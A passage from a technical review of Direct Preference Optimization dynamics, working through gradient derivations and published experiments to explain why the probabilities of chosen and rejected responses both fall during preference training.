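Multiplying the averages by the counts attributes about 68% of the net fall in each model to the outliers. This somewhat overstates their importance, because many of the remaining tokens rose and offset other falls. Many of the outliers carried little content. In Mistral, 31% were function words and punctuation, and in OLMo about a fifth were whitespace, nearly all of it line breaks. A response can therefore lose much of its probability because the model has become less likely to break a line or end a sentence where the response does, while most of the response's wording remains about as likely as before.

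The paper does not specify whether these figures come from chosen or rejected responses, but its abstract uses the finding to explain how models improve while their chosen responses become less likely. If the figures apply to chosen responses, much of the fall in those responses' log-probability happens at a small number of tokens. This supports the idea that long responses are fragile, and it means that a large drop in a chosen response's log-probability is weak evidence that tokens throughout the response have become less likely.

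A fall of 10 nats in the log-probability of one token in a chosen response does not show that suppression is easier in training. The loss pushes up the log-probability of every token in a chosen response, so the fall must be a side effect of updates elsewhere, through parameters that many tokens share. Outlier tokens cannot fully explain why chosen responses become less likely, since Razin and colleagues also observed this likelihood displacement in single-token responses.

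It is still unclear whether rejected responses fall across many tokens or only a few. The loss pushes all of their tokens down, but the distances calculated above suggest that how far each one falls could depend on how confident the model was at that token. Mouiche and Bahi come closest to measuring this. Their method has to detect when a rejected response has already become very improbable, and they tried using the geometric mean of its token probabilities and their tenth percentile. The percentile worked slightly better, which hints that the least likely tokens carry information that is lost in an average. But neither measure would reveal a collapse at a single token. In the 200-token example, cutting one token's probability to 10⁻⁸ lowers the geometric mean only from 0.80 to 0.73 and leaves the tenth percentile at 0.80. The 26 nats that rejected responses lost in their Pythia run could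 therefore come from a fall across most tokens or from a few tokens whose probability is now close to zero.

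## Whether training pushes rejected responses down faster

Having more room to fall does not make a response's probability fall faster. The claim that training lowers rejected responses faster than it raises chosen ones comes mainly from two calculations published in 2024. Their algebra is correct, but they describe how the loss changes with probability, while training adjusts the model's parameters.

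### The gradient-ratio results

Feng and colleagues summarise the state of training with two numbers, the factors by which the probabilities of the two responses have changed since the reference model:

x₁ = π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)

x₂ = π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)

The margin is log x₁ − log x₂, so the DPO loss for one pair becomes

L = −log [x₁ᵝ / (x₁ᵝ + x₂ᵝ)]

Differentiating with respect to each number gives

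∂L/∂x₁ = −β · w / x₁

∂L/∂x₂ = β · w / x₂

where w = x₂ᵝ / (x₁ᵝ + x₂ᵝ). This w is the weight σ(−β · m) from the DPO gradient, written differently. It appears in both lines, so the sizes of the two gradients stand in the ratio x₂ to x₁. Suppose the chosen response has become 1.2 times as likely as before and the rejected one 0.3 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the gradients are −0.039 and 0.155, a ratio of one to four. Feng and colleagues argue that x₁ rises above one during training and x₂ falls below it, so the rejected response always has the larger gradient. Their conclusion that suppression is faster rests on this step.

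Yan and colleagues differentiate with respect to the plain probabilities instead. The rejected gradient is then larger than the chosen one by the factor π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x). They add as a corollary that when β is below one and the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient with respect to that probability grows without bound, while the gradient with respect to the chosen response's probability shrinks to zero. They use this limit to explain the "degradation into response suppression" mentioned earlier.

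Cho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the shape of the logarithm. Raising the probability of a chosen response from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.29 nats to the margin, while lowering that of a rejected one from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 0.41, so the same change in probability adds more to the margin on the rejected side.

Later work built on these results. *SGDPO* (2025) bases a new method on the ratio x₂/x₁. *InfoPO* (2025) argues that a vanishing rejected probability causes a "substantial parameter update". *BPO* (2025) attributes an overemphasis on rejected responses to a "mismatch in task difficulty", which is the closest of the three to the task-difficulty view in wording.

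### Yan and colleagues' toy model

Yan and colleagues designed the toy experiment described earlier, with four prompts and ten possible responses, to illustrate the corollary. A three-layer network receives a prompt and outputs a probability for each response. Each prompt has one best response, and each training pair compares it with another response picked at random. In their plots, over 2,000 passes, the probabilities of rejected responses fall to around 10⁻³⁸ and the corresponding gradients rise to around 10³⁸, both close to the limits of 32-bit arithmetic. They attribute the late decline in the probabilities of chosen responses to this growing imbalance.

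Yan and colleagues also used the toy model to explain why on-policy data tends to work better. A starting probability of 0.12 represents a response the model itself would write, and 0.02 represents one from elsewhere. Of the four combinations, starting both the chosen and rejected responses at 0.12 gave the best result. The probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6, and little probability went to the two responses that never appeared in training. They attribute this to the rejected response starting higher and so taking longer to approach zero, which postpones the imbalance.

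The comparison also changes how much probability the two unseen responses start with, because all ten probabilities must sum to one. The unseen responses share 0.04 when the eight training responses start at 0.12 each, but 0.84 when the training responses start at 0.02 each, as in the off-policy runs. That difference could by itself explain why the unseen responses end up with more probability in the off-policy runs.

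### The same loss in log-probabilities

The ratio x₂/x₁ equals e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin. At the start of training, x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the ratio is exactly one and the gradients for the two responses are equal in size. The ratio shrinks as the margin grows, reaching 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 20 nats, regardless of which response's probability changed. Because the ratio only restates the margin, it cannot explain how the margin arose.

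The size of a gradient also depends on the variable. Suppose the reference model gave the chosen response a probability of 0.05 and the rejected one 0.40, and training has moved them to 0.06 and 0.12. This is the earlier example with x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 0.3. With β = 0.1:

| Variable | Gradient for chosen response (size) | Gradient for rejected response (size) |
|---|---|---|
| Change factor (x₁, x₂) | 0.039 | 0.155 |
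| Plain probability | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Log-probability | 0.047 | 0.047 |

All three rows describe the same model and the same loss. The rejected gradient is four times as large as the chosen one when measured with Feng and colleagues' variable, half as large with Yan and colleagues' variable, and the same size with log-probabilities.

What matters for training is the gradient with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the rejected response contributes the gradient with respect to its probability, multiplied by the rate at which each parameter changes that probability:

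(β · w / π(y⁻ | x)) · ∇π(y⁻ | x) = β · w · ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)

The two sides are equal because ∇π is π times ∇ log π. The probability in the denominator cancels, and the divergence disappears with it. Suppose both responses start at 0.1, the chosen one stays there, and the rejected one falls:

| Rejected response's probability | Gradient with respect to that probability | Push on its log-probability (β · w) |
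|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 9.1 × 10⁸ | 0.0091 |
| 10⁻²¹ | 9.9 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00099 |

As the values in the middle column grow very large, the push on the rejected response that reaches the parameters shrinks. The push on the chosen response shrinks at the same rate, since it has the same coefficient. The argument in *InfoPO* fails because a very improbable response has a very large 1/π but a proportionally small ∇π.

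Some of the papers that use the ratio also contain this correction. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, note that DPO's gradients with respect to log-probabilities are "balanced by construction" and that the asymmetry exists only for probabilities and their ratios. Their method equalises the gradients with respect to probabilities by giving the chosen response a larger coefficient, which deliberately unbalances the gradients with respect to log-probabilities. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues find that the gradients for individual tokens' logits are "at the same scale level" for both responses, but maintain that the problem returns for whole sequences. However, a sequence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, with the same coefficient throughout.

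Their comparison with reward models has the same mismatch of variables. They call reward-model training balanced because the gradients with respect to the two rewards are equal and opposite, but for DPO they differentiate with respect to probabilities. DPO's gradients with respect to its implicit rewards are also equal and opposite.

### One softmax, three responses

Equal pushes on two log-probabilities can move them by different amounts. The simplest case to work out is a model that chooses among a few complete responses with a single softmax and has a separate, freely adjustable logit for each response.

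Let A be the chosen response and B the rejected one. In the difference log p(A) − log p(B), the softmax's normalising sum cancels and leaves only the difference between the two logits. A small training step therefore raises A's logit by some amount s, lowers B's by s, and leaves all other logits alone. The normalising sum still changes, because A and B both contribute to it. Its logarithm changes by s · (p(A) − p(B)), and every response's log-probability loses that amount. Writing d for p(A) − p(B), the changes in log-probability are:

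- chosen response: s · (1 − d)
- rejected response: −s · (1 + d)
- every other response: −s · d

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a general formula for many pairs at once, and these three lines are its simplest case. If three responses start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the changes in units of s are:

| Response | Starting probability | A chosen, B rejected | B chosen, A rejected |
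|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The less likely response moves further in both columns. Swapping the labels reverses the direction of every change but not its size. In this model, the rejected response moves faster only if it is already less likely than the chosen one; being rejected does not itself speed it up. The chosen response usually becomes the more likely of the two as training proceeds, so the rejected one then moves faster, as expected, but never more than twice as fast as it would if the two had started equally likely.

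The ordering reverses for plain probabilities. With A chosen, its probability rises by 0.36 while B's falls by 0.33 and C's by 0.03, again in units of s. Chen and colleagues illustrate the gradient imbalance with a chosen response at 0.10 and a rejected one at 0.02, where the gradient for the chosen response is only a fifth as large. In a single softmax, a step from that point raises the chosen probability by 0.092 and lowers the rejected one by 0.022, so the response with the smaller gradient moves about four times as fast. This happens because the chain rule cancels the 1/π in the gradient, and converting the change in log-probability back into a change in probability then multiplies by π. Feng and colleagues' conclusion, taken literally as a statement about probabilities, is therefore backwards in the case where one would expect it to hold most clearly.

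The chosen response's probability never falls here, because d is always less than one. This is true for steps of any size, since raising A's logit and lowering B's can only increase A's probability. Each prompt in Yan and colleagues' toy experiment has a single best response, so that response could not have declined if the logits were independent. The late decline must come from the network, whose parameters all four prompts share, and not from the gradient ratio.

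For long responses, even the mild asymmetry in these formulas practically disappears. When two responses have probabilities near 10⁻⁶⁰, d is practically zero, so the chosen one would rise as fast as the rejected one falls. If real long responses move at different speeds, the cause must be how a language model builds them from tokens.

### Feedback at the level of tokens

Once two responses differ, their next tokens follow different texts and no longer compete in the same softmax. How fast training moves each token then depends on that token's own probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives a DPO gradient of size β · w · (1 − p) for the logit of a token in a chosen response, where p is the token's probability. Training therefore barely raises the logits of tokens that already have a high probability.

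Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, point out that this factor, 1 − p, shrinks as training raises a token's probability, which slows the rise, and grows as training lowers it, which speeds up the fall. Because 1 − p cannot exceed one, the push on a token that starts at a probability of 0.8 can grow to at most five times its initial size, while the push on a token that starts at 0.01 can barely grow.

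A small calculation shows how much this matters. Take a chosen and a rejected token in separate contexts, each with a single rival token and a starting probability of 0.5. Let training push both equally, in small steps, and add up the pushes:

| Total push | Chosen token | Rejected token | Rejected change relative to chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.524 (+0.048 nats) | 0.474 (−0.053 nats) | 1.1 times |
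| 1 | 0.688 (+0.32 nats) | 0.218 (−0.83 nats) | 2.6 times |
| 5 | 0.898 (+0.59 nats) | 0.00012 (−8.3 nats) | 14 times |

Even when both tokens start with the same probability, training lowers the rejected token's log-probability more than it raises the chosen token's. This part of premise 2 still holds after the change of variables. Like the logit distances calculated earlier, the asymmetry is almost absent at first and grows as training continues. It is also weaker for tokens that start unlikely. From a starting probability of 0.1, a total push of one raises the chosen token's log-probability by 1.25 nats and lowers the rejected token's by 1.82.

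DPO's weight w scales both pushes equally, so training moves down the same rows of the table more slowly and the asymmetry remains. Mao and colleagues credit the weight with preventing the collapse that training without it can cause, but they argue that it protects less well when the two responses are nearly identical, as in many mathematics datasets. In their example, the responses differ in one token, and the correct token has probability 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. The log-probabilities differ by only 2.8 nats (they give 1.2, in base-10 logarithms). If the reference model rated the two tokens equally and β is 0.1, the weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43.

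The two tokens in the example follow the same text, so they compete in one softmax. The formulas with d therefore apply, and the rejected token's fall can at most double in speed. Runaway feedback from a confident start requires separate contexts, and the responses in a similar pair have those only after they diverge.

Mao and colleagues also designed a loss whose push on a token weakens as the token's probability moves away from its reference value in either direction. They trained Mistral and Llama 3 models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Under DPO, test accuracy improved slightly and then fell sharply, while the new loss avoided the fall. This fits their account, but the new loss also drops the comparison between the two responses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the feedback. Adding an SFT-style term to DPO also prevented the collapse,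 even though that term leaves the feedback on rejected tokens in place.

### Why SFT slows the chosen response

The same factor explains why the log-probabilities of chosen responses rise slowly after SFT. If the rival tokens keep their relative shares, a token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to (1 − p)². One factor of 1 − p comes from the size of the logit update, and the other is the slope described earlier.

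Suppose that after SFT on the chosen responses, the model assigns a typical token a probability of 0.8 in those responses and 0.7 in the rejected ones, which it was not trained on. The rates of change are then proportional to 0.04 and 0.09, so from the first step of DPO the rejected response falls 2.25 times as fast as the chosen one rises. If the preference labels were swapped after SFT, the response left out of SFT would instead rise 2.25 times as fast as the other fell. The response left out of SFT therefore changes faster whether it is chosen or rejected. In most pipelines it is the rejected one, so an observer could easily mistake this effect for a general advantage of suppression.

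Mouiche and Bahi tried a variant called extended SFT, in which the model imitates both responses in each pair before preference tuning. This should make the rejected response slower to change too. In their Pythia model, rejected responses then fell by about 21.1 nats under DPO, compared with 26.4 after ordinary SFT. Chosen responses fell by 12.2 nats, compared with 11.9. The smaller fall in rejected responses is what we would expect if the confidence argument is right. But confidence can explain only why a chosen response rises slowly, not why it falls by 12 nats.

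### A formula for any model

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived the effect of one small DPO step without assuming independent logits. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters, and let s be the learning rate times β · w. Their theorem gives changes in plain probability. Dividing each by the current probability gives changes in log-probability:

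chosen: s · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

rejected: −s · (‖g⁻‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

The squared lengths ‖g⁺‖² and ‖g⁻‖² measure how much training on each response moves that same response, and the product g⁺ · g⁻ measures how much it moves the other one. For a single softmax with independent logits, the two brackets reduce to 1 − d and 1 + d, so the three-response example is a special case.

The product appears in both lines and cancels when they are added, so the two changes sum to s · (‖g⁺‖² − ‖g⁻‖²). The average of the two log-probabilities therefore falls whenever the rejected response has the longer gradient. This comparison of lengths should replace the ratio x₂/x₁. Jian and colleagues also show that the chosen response must become more likely if its gradient is longer, and the rejected response must become less likely if its gradient is longer. SFT on the chosen responses tends to shorten g⁺, which removes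 the first guarantee and makes the second more likely to apply.

The formula also allows the chosen response's log-probability to fall, if g⁺ · g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². Jian and colleagues tracked both brackets while training a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chosen bracket began positive and later turned negative. The chosen response's log-probability rose slowly before declining, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

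One of their corollaries needs a correction. It states that the chosen response's plain probability always improves relative to the rejected one's, so if both fall, the rejected one falls by more. The proof uses an inequality that holds only when g⁺ · g⁻ is zero or negative. Suppose g⁺ and g⁻ have squared lengths of 4 and 9, g⁺ · g⁻ is 5, and the chosen and rejected probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. In units of s, the chosen probability then falls by 0.5 and the rejected one by only 0.4. The log-probabilities change by −1 and −4, so the log-probability margin still grows by 3.

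*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the rate at which the margin between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities changes in the limit of very small steps. When a model trains on a single pair, this rate is proportional to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The rate cannot be negative, so the margin cannot shrink. With many pairs, each pair's updates also affect the other pairs' margins, and some of those can shrink.

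### Measurements in two larger models

Yan and colleagues repeated their four on-policy and off-policy combinations with real language models, Baichuan2 at 13 and 33 billion parameters, using one pass of DPO on mathematics problems. The chosen solutions came from either the 33-billion-parameter model or the dataset, and the rejected ones came from either the 33-billion-parameter model or an older Qwen model. The changes below, in nats per token, are calculated from the average log-probabilities they report before and after training.

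| Source of chosen / rejected | 13B: chosen | 13B: rejected | 33B: chosen | 33B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset / Baichuan | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

If confidence determines speed, the response that starts out less likely should move further. The two middle rows test this best because their responses start far apart. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the prediction holds in both rows. The model's own solutions began at about −0.35 nats per token, and solutions from elsewhere at −1.43 and −1.12. When the unlikely solution was the chosen one, it rose twice as far as the rejected one fell, which contradicts any rule that DPO works mainly by suppression. When the unlikely solution was the rejected one,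 it accounted for almost all the movement.

Starting confidence explains the 13-billion model's results less well. With chosen solutions from the dataset, the rejected response was more likely than the chosen one and still moved six times as far. This may be partly because the model trained on the larger model's solutions, to which it assigned an average log-probability of about −0.92 nats per token, so even its nominally on-policy responses had many uncertain tokens. A per-token average is also only a rough guide to gradient length. Across both models, the rejected response moved further in seven of the eight runs, including two where it began slightly more likely than the chosen one. Starting confidence therefore does not explain the whole asymmetry, and the feedback that speeds up falling tokens is one possible explanation for the rest.

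The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell only in the top row, where both responses came from the Baichuan model. These runs also gave the best results, with the share of test answers earning full marks rising from 32.2% to 37.1% in the smaller model and from 44.5% to 47.5% in the larger. Yan and colleagues attribute these gains to the slow decline of the rejected responses. But the gradient imbalance was supposed to explain why chosen responses become less likely, and that happened only where the rejected ones had barely moved. If the logits were independent, the chosen responses could not have become less likely at all, so the decline must come from parameters that the two responses share.

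## Why chosen responses fall along with rejected ones

Because all responses share the model's parameters, an update meant to lower the rejected response's probability also changes the chosen one's. The main alternative to the task-difficulty view is that this sharing causes the fall in chosen responses' probability. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues named the effect gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), meaning that the change in each response's log-probability depends on the gradient of the other's.

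### One update, two responses

Jian and colleagues' formula for log-probability changes, given above, also appears in the earlier paper by Yuan and colleagues, and it takes only two lines to derive. A DPO step on one pair changes the parameters by s · (g⁺ − g⁻), where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a small step, a response's log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that parameter change:

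chosen: s · g⁺ · (g⁺ − g⁻) = s · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

rejected: s · g⁻ · (g⁺ − g⁻) = s · (g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

Three outcomes are possible, depending on the size of g⁺ · g⁻:

| Size of g⁺ · g⁻ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| More than ‖g⁺‖², less than ‖g⁻‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| More than ‖g⁻‖², less than ‖g⁺‖² | Rises further | Rises |

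The chosen response's probability cannot fall while the rejected one's rises. That would require the dot product of two vectors to exceed both of their squared lengths, which is impossible because the dot product never exceeds the product of their lengths.

In the earlier example, the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the product is 5. In units of s, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by −1 and that of the rejected one by −4. If the squared lengths are swapped, the changes are +4 and +1, and the margin still grows by 3.

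Exchanging the lengths is equivalent to swapping the pair's labels, which reverses the sign of every change but keeps its size, as in the single softmax. So if the first DPO step on a pair lowers the probabilities of both responses, the same step with the labels swapped would raise both. If raters assigned labels at random, the first steps would raise both probabilities as often as they lowered both. A consistent fall must therefore come from a systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses, or from effects that build up over many steps.

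This defines "easier to suppress" precisely. The rejected response has the longer gradient, so the same push moves it further. But a longer gradient makes a response easier to move in either direction, so at the first step it would be just as easy to boost as to suppress.

### Mistral and Llama-3

Yuan and colleagues ran DPO on TL;DR, the set of Reddit summaries that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had used. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one pass with β = 0.1, without first doing SFT on the summaries, and tracked the log-probabilities of held-out pairs. The margin between chosen and rejected summaries grew in both models. Both kinds of summary became more likely overall in Mistral, especially towards the end of training, and less likely in Llama-3. Within each run, the two log-probabilities also rose and fell together from step to step.

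Training made the rejected summaries more likely in the Mistral run, which counts against a universal rule that suppression is easier. If the rejected responses were unsafe answers, this would probably be worse than a fall in the chosen ones. But it is only one run, and when Yuan and colleagues compare training methods, they describe both log-probabilities as tending to fall under DPO. They add that the rejected gradient is often larger, which makes a joint fall more likely than a joint rise. The direction also varies among Mistral models. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained another 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on comparisons between assistant replies, and DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses.

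Response length and the model's confidence are two likely reasons the rejected gradient is so often longer. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a response with more tokens tends to have a longer one. Confidence matters because a token's gradient with respect to the logits shrinks as the token's probability p rises. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives the sum of that gradient's absolute values as 2(1 − p). This is why SFT on the chosen responses, which raises p, tends to shorten g⁺, as noted earlier. However, the formula applies to the logits, and the network between the logits and the parameters can lengthen or shorten these gradients.

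### How a shared token can lower both responses

The other factor is the product g⁺ · g⁻, which tends to be large when the two responses share many tokens. Yuan and colleagues worked through an example from the *Smaug* paper in which the responses differ by only one word in the middle. Before that word, the model predicts the same tokens from the same text, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. At that word, the chosen token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls. After it, the tokens are the same again but follow different text.

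Suppose the next shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.7 after the rejected one, with a single rival token in each case. Suppose also that changes to the logits in one context carry over fully to the other, which is the extreme case of shared parameters. The chosen response pushes the token's logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the net push is downward. In units of s, the token's log-probability falls by 0.04 nats in the chosen response and 0.12 in the rejected one.

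Both responses therefore lose probability at each token they share in the ending, and a longer shared ending adds more such losses. This result depends on an assumption Yuan and colleagues take from *Smaug*, that the model assigns the shared tokens higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one. If it assigned them lower probability after the chosen word, the same arithmetic would make both responses more likely.

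One experiment tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained to label the sentiment of tweets. In one version, the chosen and rejected answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". In two others, a short or long ending followed that word, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen answer became more likely only in the single-word version. It became less likely with the short ending, and even less likely with the long one.

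The cosine similarity of the gradients (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) followed the same order. It soon turned negative for single-word answers, but was positive for answers with endings and higher for the longer ending. Yuan and colleagues also compared the gradients of individual tokens in one pair of answers that shared a beginning and an ending. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical tokens were almost parallel.

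The formulas predicted the direction of change less well. In the versions with endings, the chosen answer became less likely even though the measured product never reached the level at which the formulas predict a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. Their experiment supports the link between shared tokens and chosen responses becoming less likely, but not the exact threshold. Chen, Wu and colleagues, who use similar formulas, say theirs are not meant to predict exact trajectories.

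### One prompt, one token

Chosen responses also become less likely when they share no tokens with the rejected ones, so shared endings cannot be the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, with one token as the chosen answer and another as the rejected answer. After one pass of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt.

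| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability at the start | At its lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Each figure is the largest drop at any point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, so some of the lost probability may have returned by the end.

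These results show that several proposed causes are not necessary for chosen responses to become less likely. The drop occurred even though the responses were short and no other training pairs interfered. Razin and colleagues also found similar drops in base models that had skipped SFT. Long responses, interference from other pairs, and prior SFT may still make the drop worse in ordinary training.

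The experiment is also relevant to the task-difficulty view. The idea that a response has more ways to fall than to rise does not apply to a single-token answer, which has no long sequence for one bad token to spoil. The ceiling still limits how far the chosen token can rise, since a token at probability 0.99 can gain only 0.01 nats, but it cannot explain why the log-probability of "No" fell by about 4.4 nats in OLMo.

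How similar the chosen and rejected responses are in meaning does not predict how much probability the chosen one loses. In Llama-3, "Yes" lost more probability when the rejected token was its opposite, "No", than "Sure" did when the rejected token was its near-synonym, "Yes". These examples suggest that the drop depends on similarity between the model's internal vectors, which need not match similarity in meaning. Several papers, including *DPO-Shift* (2025), nevertheless name semantic similarity between the two responses as an important cause.

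### The vectors behind a prediction

The network turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding, h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding W, and the token's logit is the dot product of W and h. When DPO trains on a pair of single-token responses, it moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's.

A toy example shows how this can lower the chosen token's probability. Suppose each token's vector is a single number that measures how negative the answer is, with Yes at −2, No at 2 and Never at 3. Training the model to prefer No over Never moves h in the direction 2 − 3 = −1, toward less negative answers. Per unit of movement, the logit of No falls by 2, that of Never falls by 3, and that of Yes rises by 2. The margin between No and Never grows as intended, but both fall relative to Yes. If the probabilities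 start at 0.85 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.10 for Yes, their log-probabilities initially change at rates of −0.35, −1.35 and +3.65.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this in a model that treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable. The chosen token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, when its unembedding points in a similar direction to the rejected token's. The same happens when other likely tokens have unembeddings that point along W⁺ − W⁻, as the unembedding of Yes does in the example.

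Training also changes the unembeddings, and that part of the update always raises the chosen token. Razin and colleagues showed that if h stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the chosen token never loses probability. Yuan and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a single-token answer when only the last layer trains and the model starts out evenly divided among several tokens. This result also limits how much the squeezing effect can explain. The original analysis of that effect used a model with a fixed h, where the upward push on the chosen token offsets the squeeze, so the fall depends on changes deeper in the network.

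### A similarity score for pairs

In longer responses, every position has its own hidden embedding. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. In their theorem, each product of two embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. They found that most of these coefficients are positive and set them all to one, so computing the score takes one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

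To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took five groups of 512, one from each end of the ranking and one around each quartile. They ran DPO on each group separately. In OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher CHES scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. Results on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, were similar.

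Chosen responses rise in one group of pairs and fall in another under the same loss, which is strong evidence against explanations that rely on the loss alone. Feng and colleagues based their claim that suppression is faster than boosting on a ratio that equals one for every pair at the start of training, whatever the responses contain, so it doesn't explain why the two groups differ.

Two other measures of similarity, edit distance and the dot product of the final hidden embeddings, failed the same test. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the *Smaug* paper had linked it to the problem. When Razin and colleagues grouped pairs by either measure, chosen responses became more likely in nearly every group. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* instead treats a pair as problematic when the reference model gives both responses similar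 likelihoods, but two equally likely responses can still have gradients that barely overlap.

Despite its name, CHES depends on the lengths of the summed embeddings as well as their similarity. Apart from its sign, it is Yuan and colleagues' expression for the chosen response, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. The score is higher when the two sums point the same way and when H⁻ is longer than H⁺. Suppose the sums point in the same direction and have lengths of 2 and 3. If the rejected response has the longer sum, the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If the chosen response has the longer sum, the score is 6 − 9 = −3. The responses are equally similar in both cases, but the scores give opposite predictions.

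In real data, Razin and colleagues observe that the rejected response is often longer in high-scoring pairs, while the chosen one is often longer in low-scoring pairs. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the dot products between embeddings of the two responses are positive, so each extra token tends to lengthen the sum. The grouping experiment therefore does not show how much of the fall comes from similarity and how much from the length of the rejected response. For this reason, Razin and colleagues normalised the score for length when they later filtered data.

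### Model capacity and competing pairs

Some earlier explanations depend on neither similarity nor a difference in difficulty. According to Razin and colleagues, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues attributed the fall partly to limited model capacity and partly to the presence of many training pairs. Having too few parameters could prevent a model from raising every chosen response while lowering every rejected one, but this doesn't explain the fall in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with a one-token answer. That model had ample capacity, yet the chosen token's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Capacity wasn't the constraint for Cho and colleagues' half-billion-parameter model either, since it could raise the probability of its chosen responses once the loss rewarded this directly.

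The number of pairs is a better-supported contributing factor. Razin and colleagues extended their theorem to many prompts with single-token answers. Training on one prompt can lower the probability of another prompt's chosen token, most obviously when the labels conflict because a token is chosen for one prompt and rejected for the other. It can also happen without a conflict. Suppose the chosen answer to prompt A is "No", while prompt B trains the model to prefer "Yes" over "Maybe". If the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "Maybe" as an answer to A, then training on B raises "Yes" for A as well and takes probability from "No". This requires the hidden embeddings of the two prompts to have a positive dot product. Razin and colleagues checked three models on one set of related prompts, and all such products were positive.

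### The case for prior SFT

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues traced the fall to the SFT stage. Their argument starts from an identity. If y is a response sampled from the reference model, its average change in log-probability is

average of [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] = −KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The right-hand side is zero when training changes nothing and negative otherwise, so any change lowers the log-probability of the reference model's typical responses on average. For example, if two responses start with probability 0.5 each and end at 0.9 and 0.1, their log-probabilities change by +0.59 and −1.61, an average of −0.51, even though their total probability stays at 1.

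The second step is that SFT on the chosen responses makes them typical of the reference model, so they should lose log-probability too. This holds only if the chosen responses behave like an unselected sample from the reference. Suppose the reference model writes both responses and a rater picks the better one. The identity then applies to the two responses together, so the chosen response's log-probability changes on average by half the margin, minus the KL divergence. With a margin of 20 nats, chosen responses fall on average only if the divergence exceeds 10 nats. This calculation applies to fresh pairs, and the changes may differ on training pairs. For on-policy data, the identity implies that rejected responses fall on average, but it doesn't determine whether chosen ones rise or fall.

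The experimental evidence for this account is mixed. The Pythia runs described earlier, with and without SFT, fit it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw a similar contrast outside language when they used a related preference-learning method on a bin-picking task, where rewards rose without SFT. But chosen responses fell in Yuan and colleagues' Llama-3 run, which had no SFT on the summaries, and in Razin and colleagues' base models.

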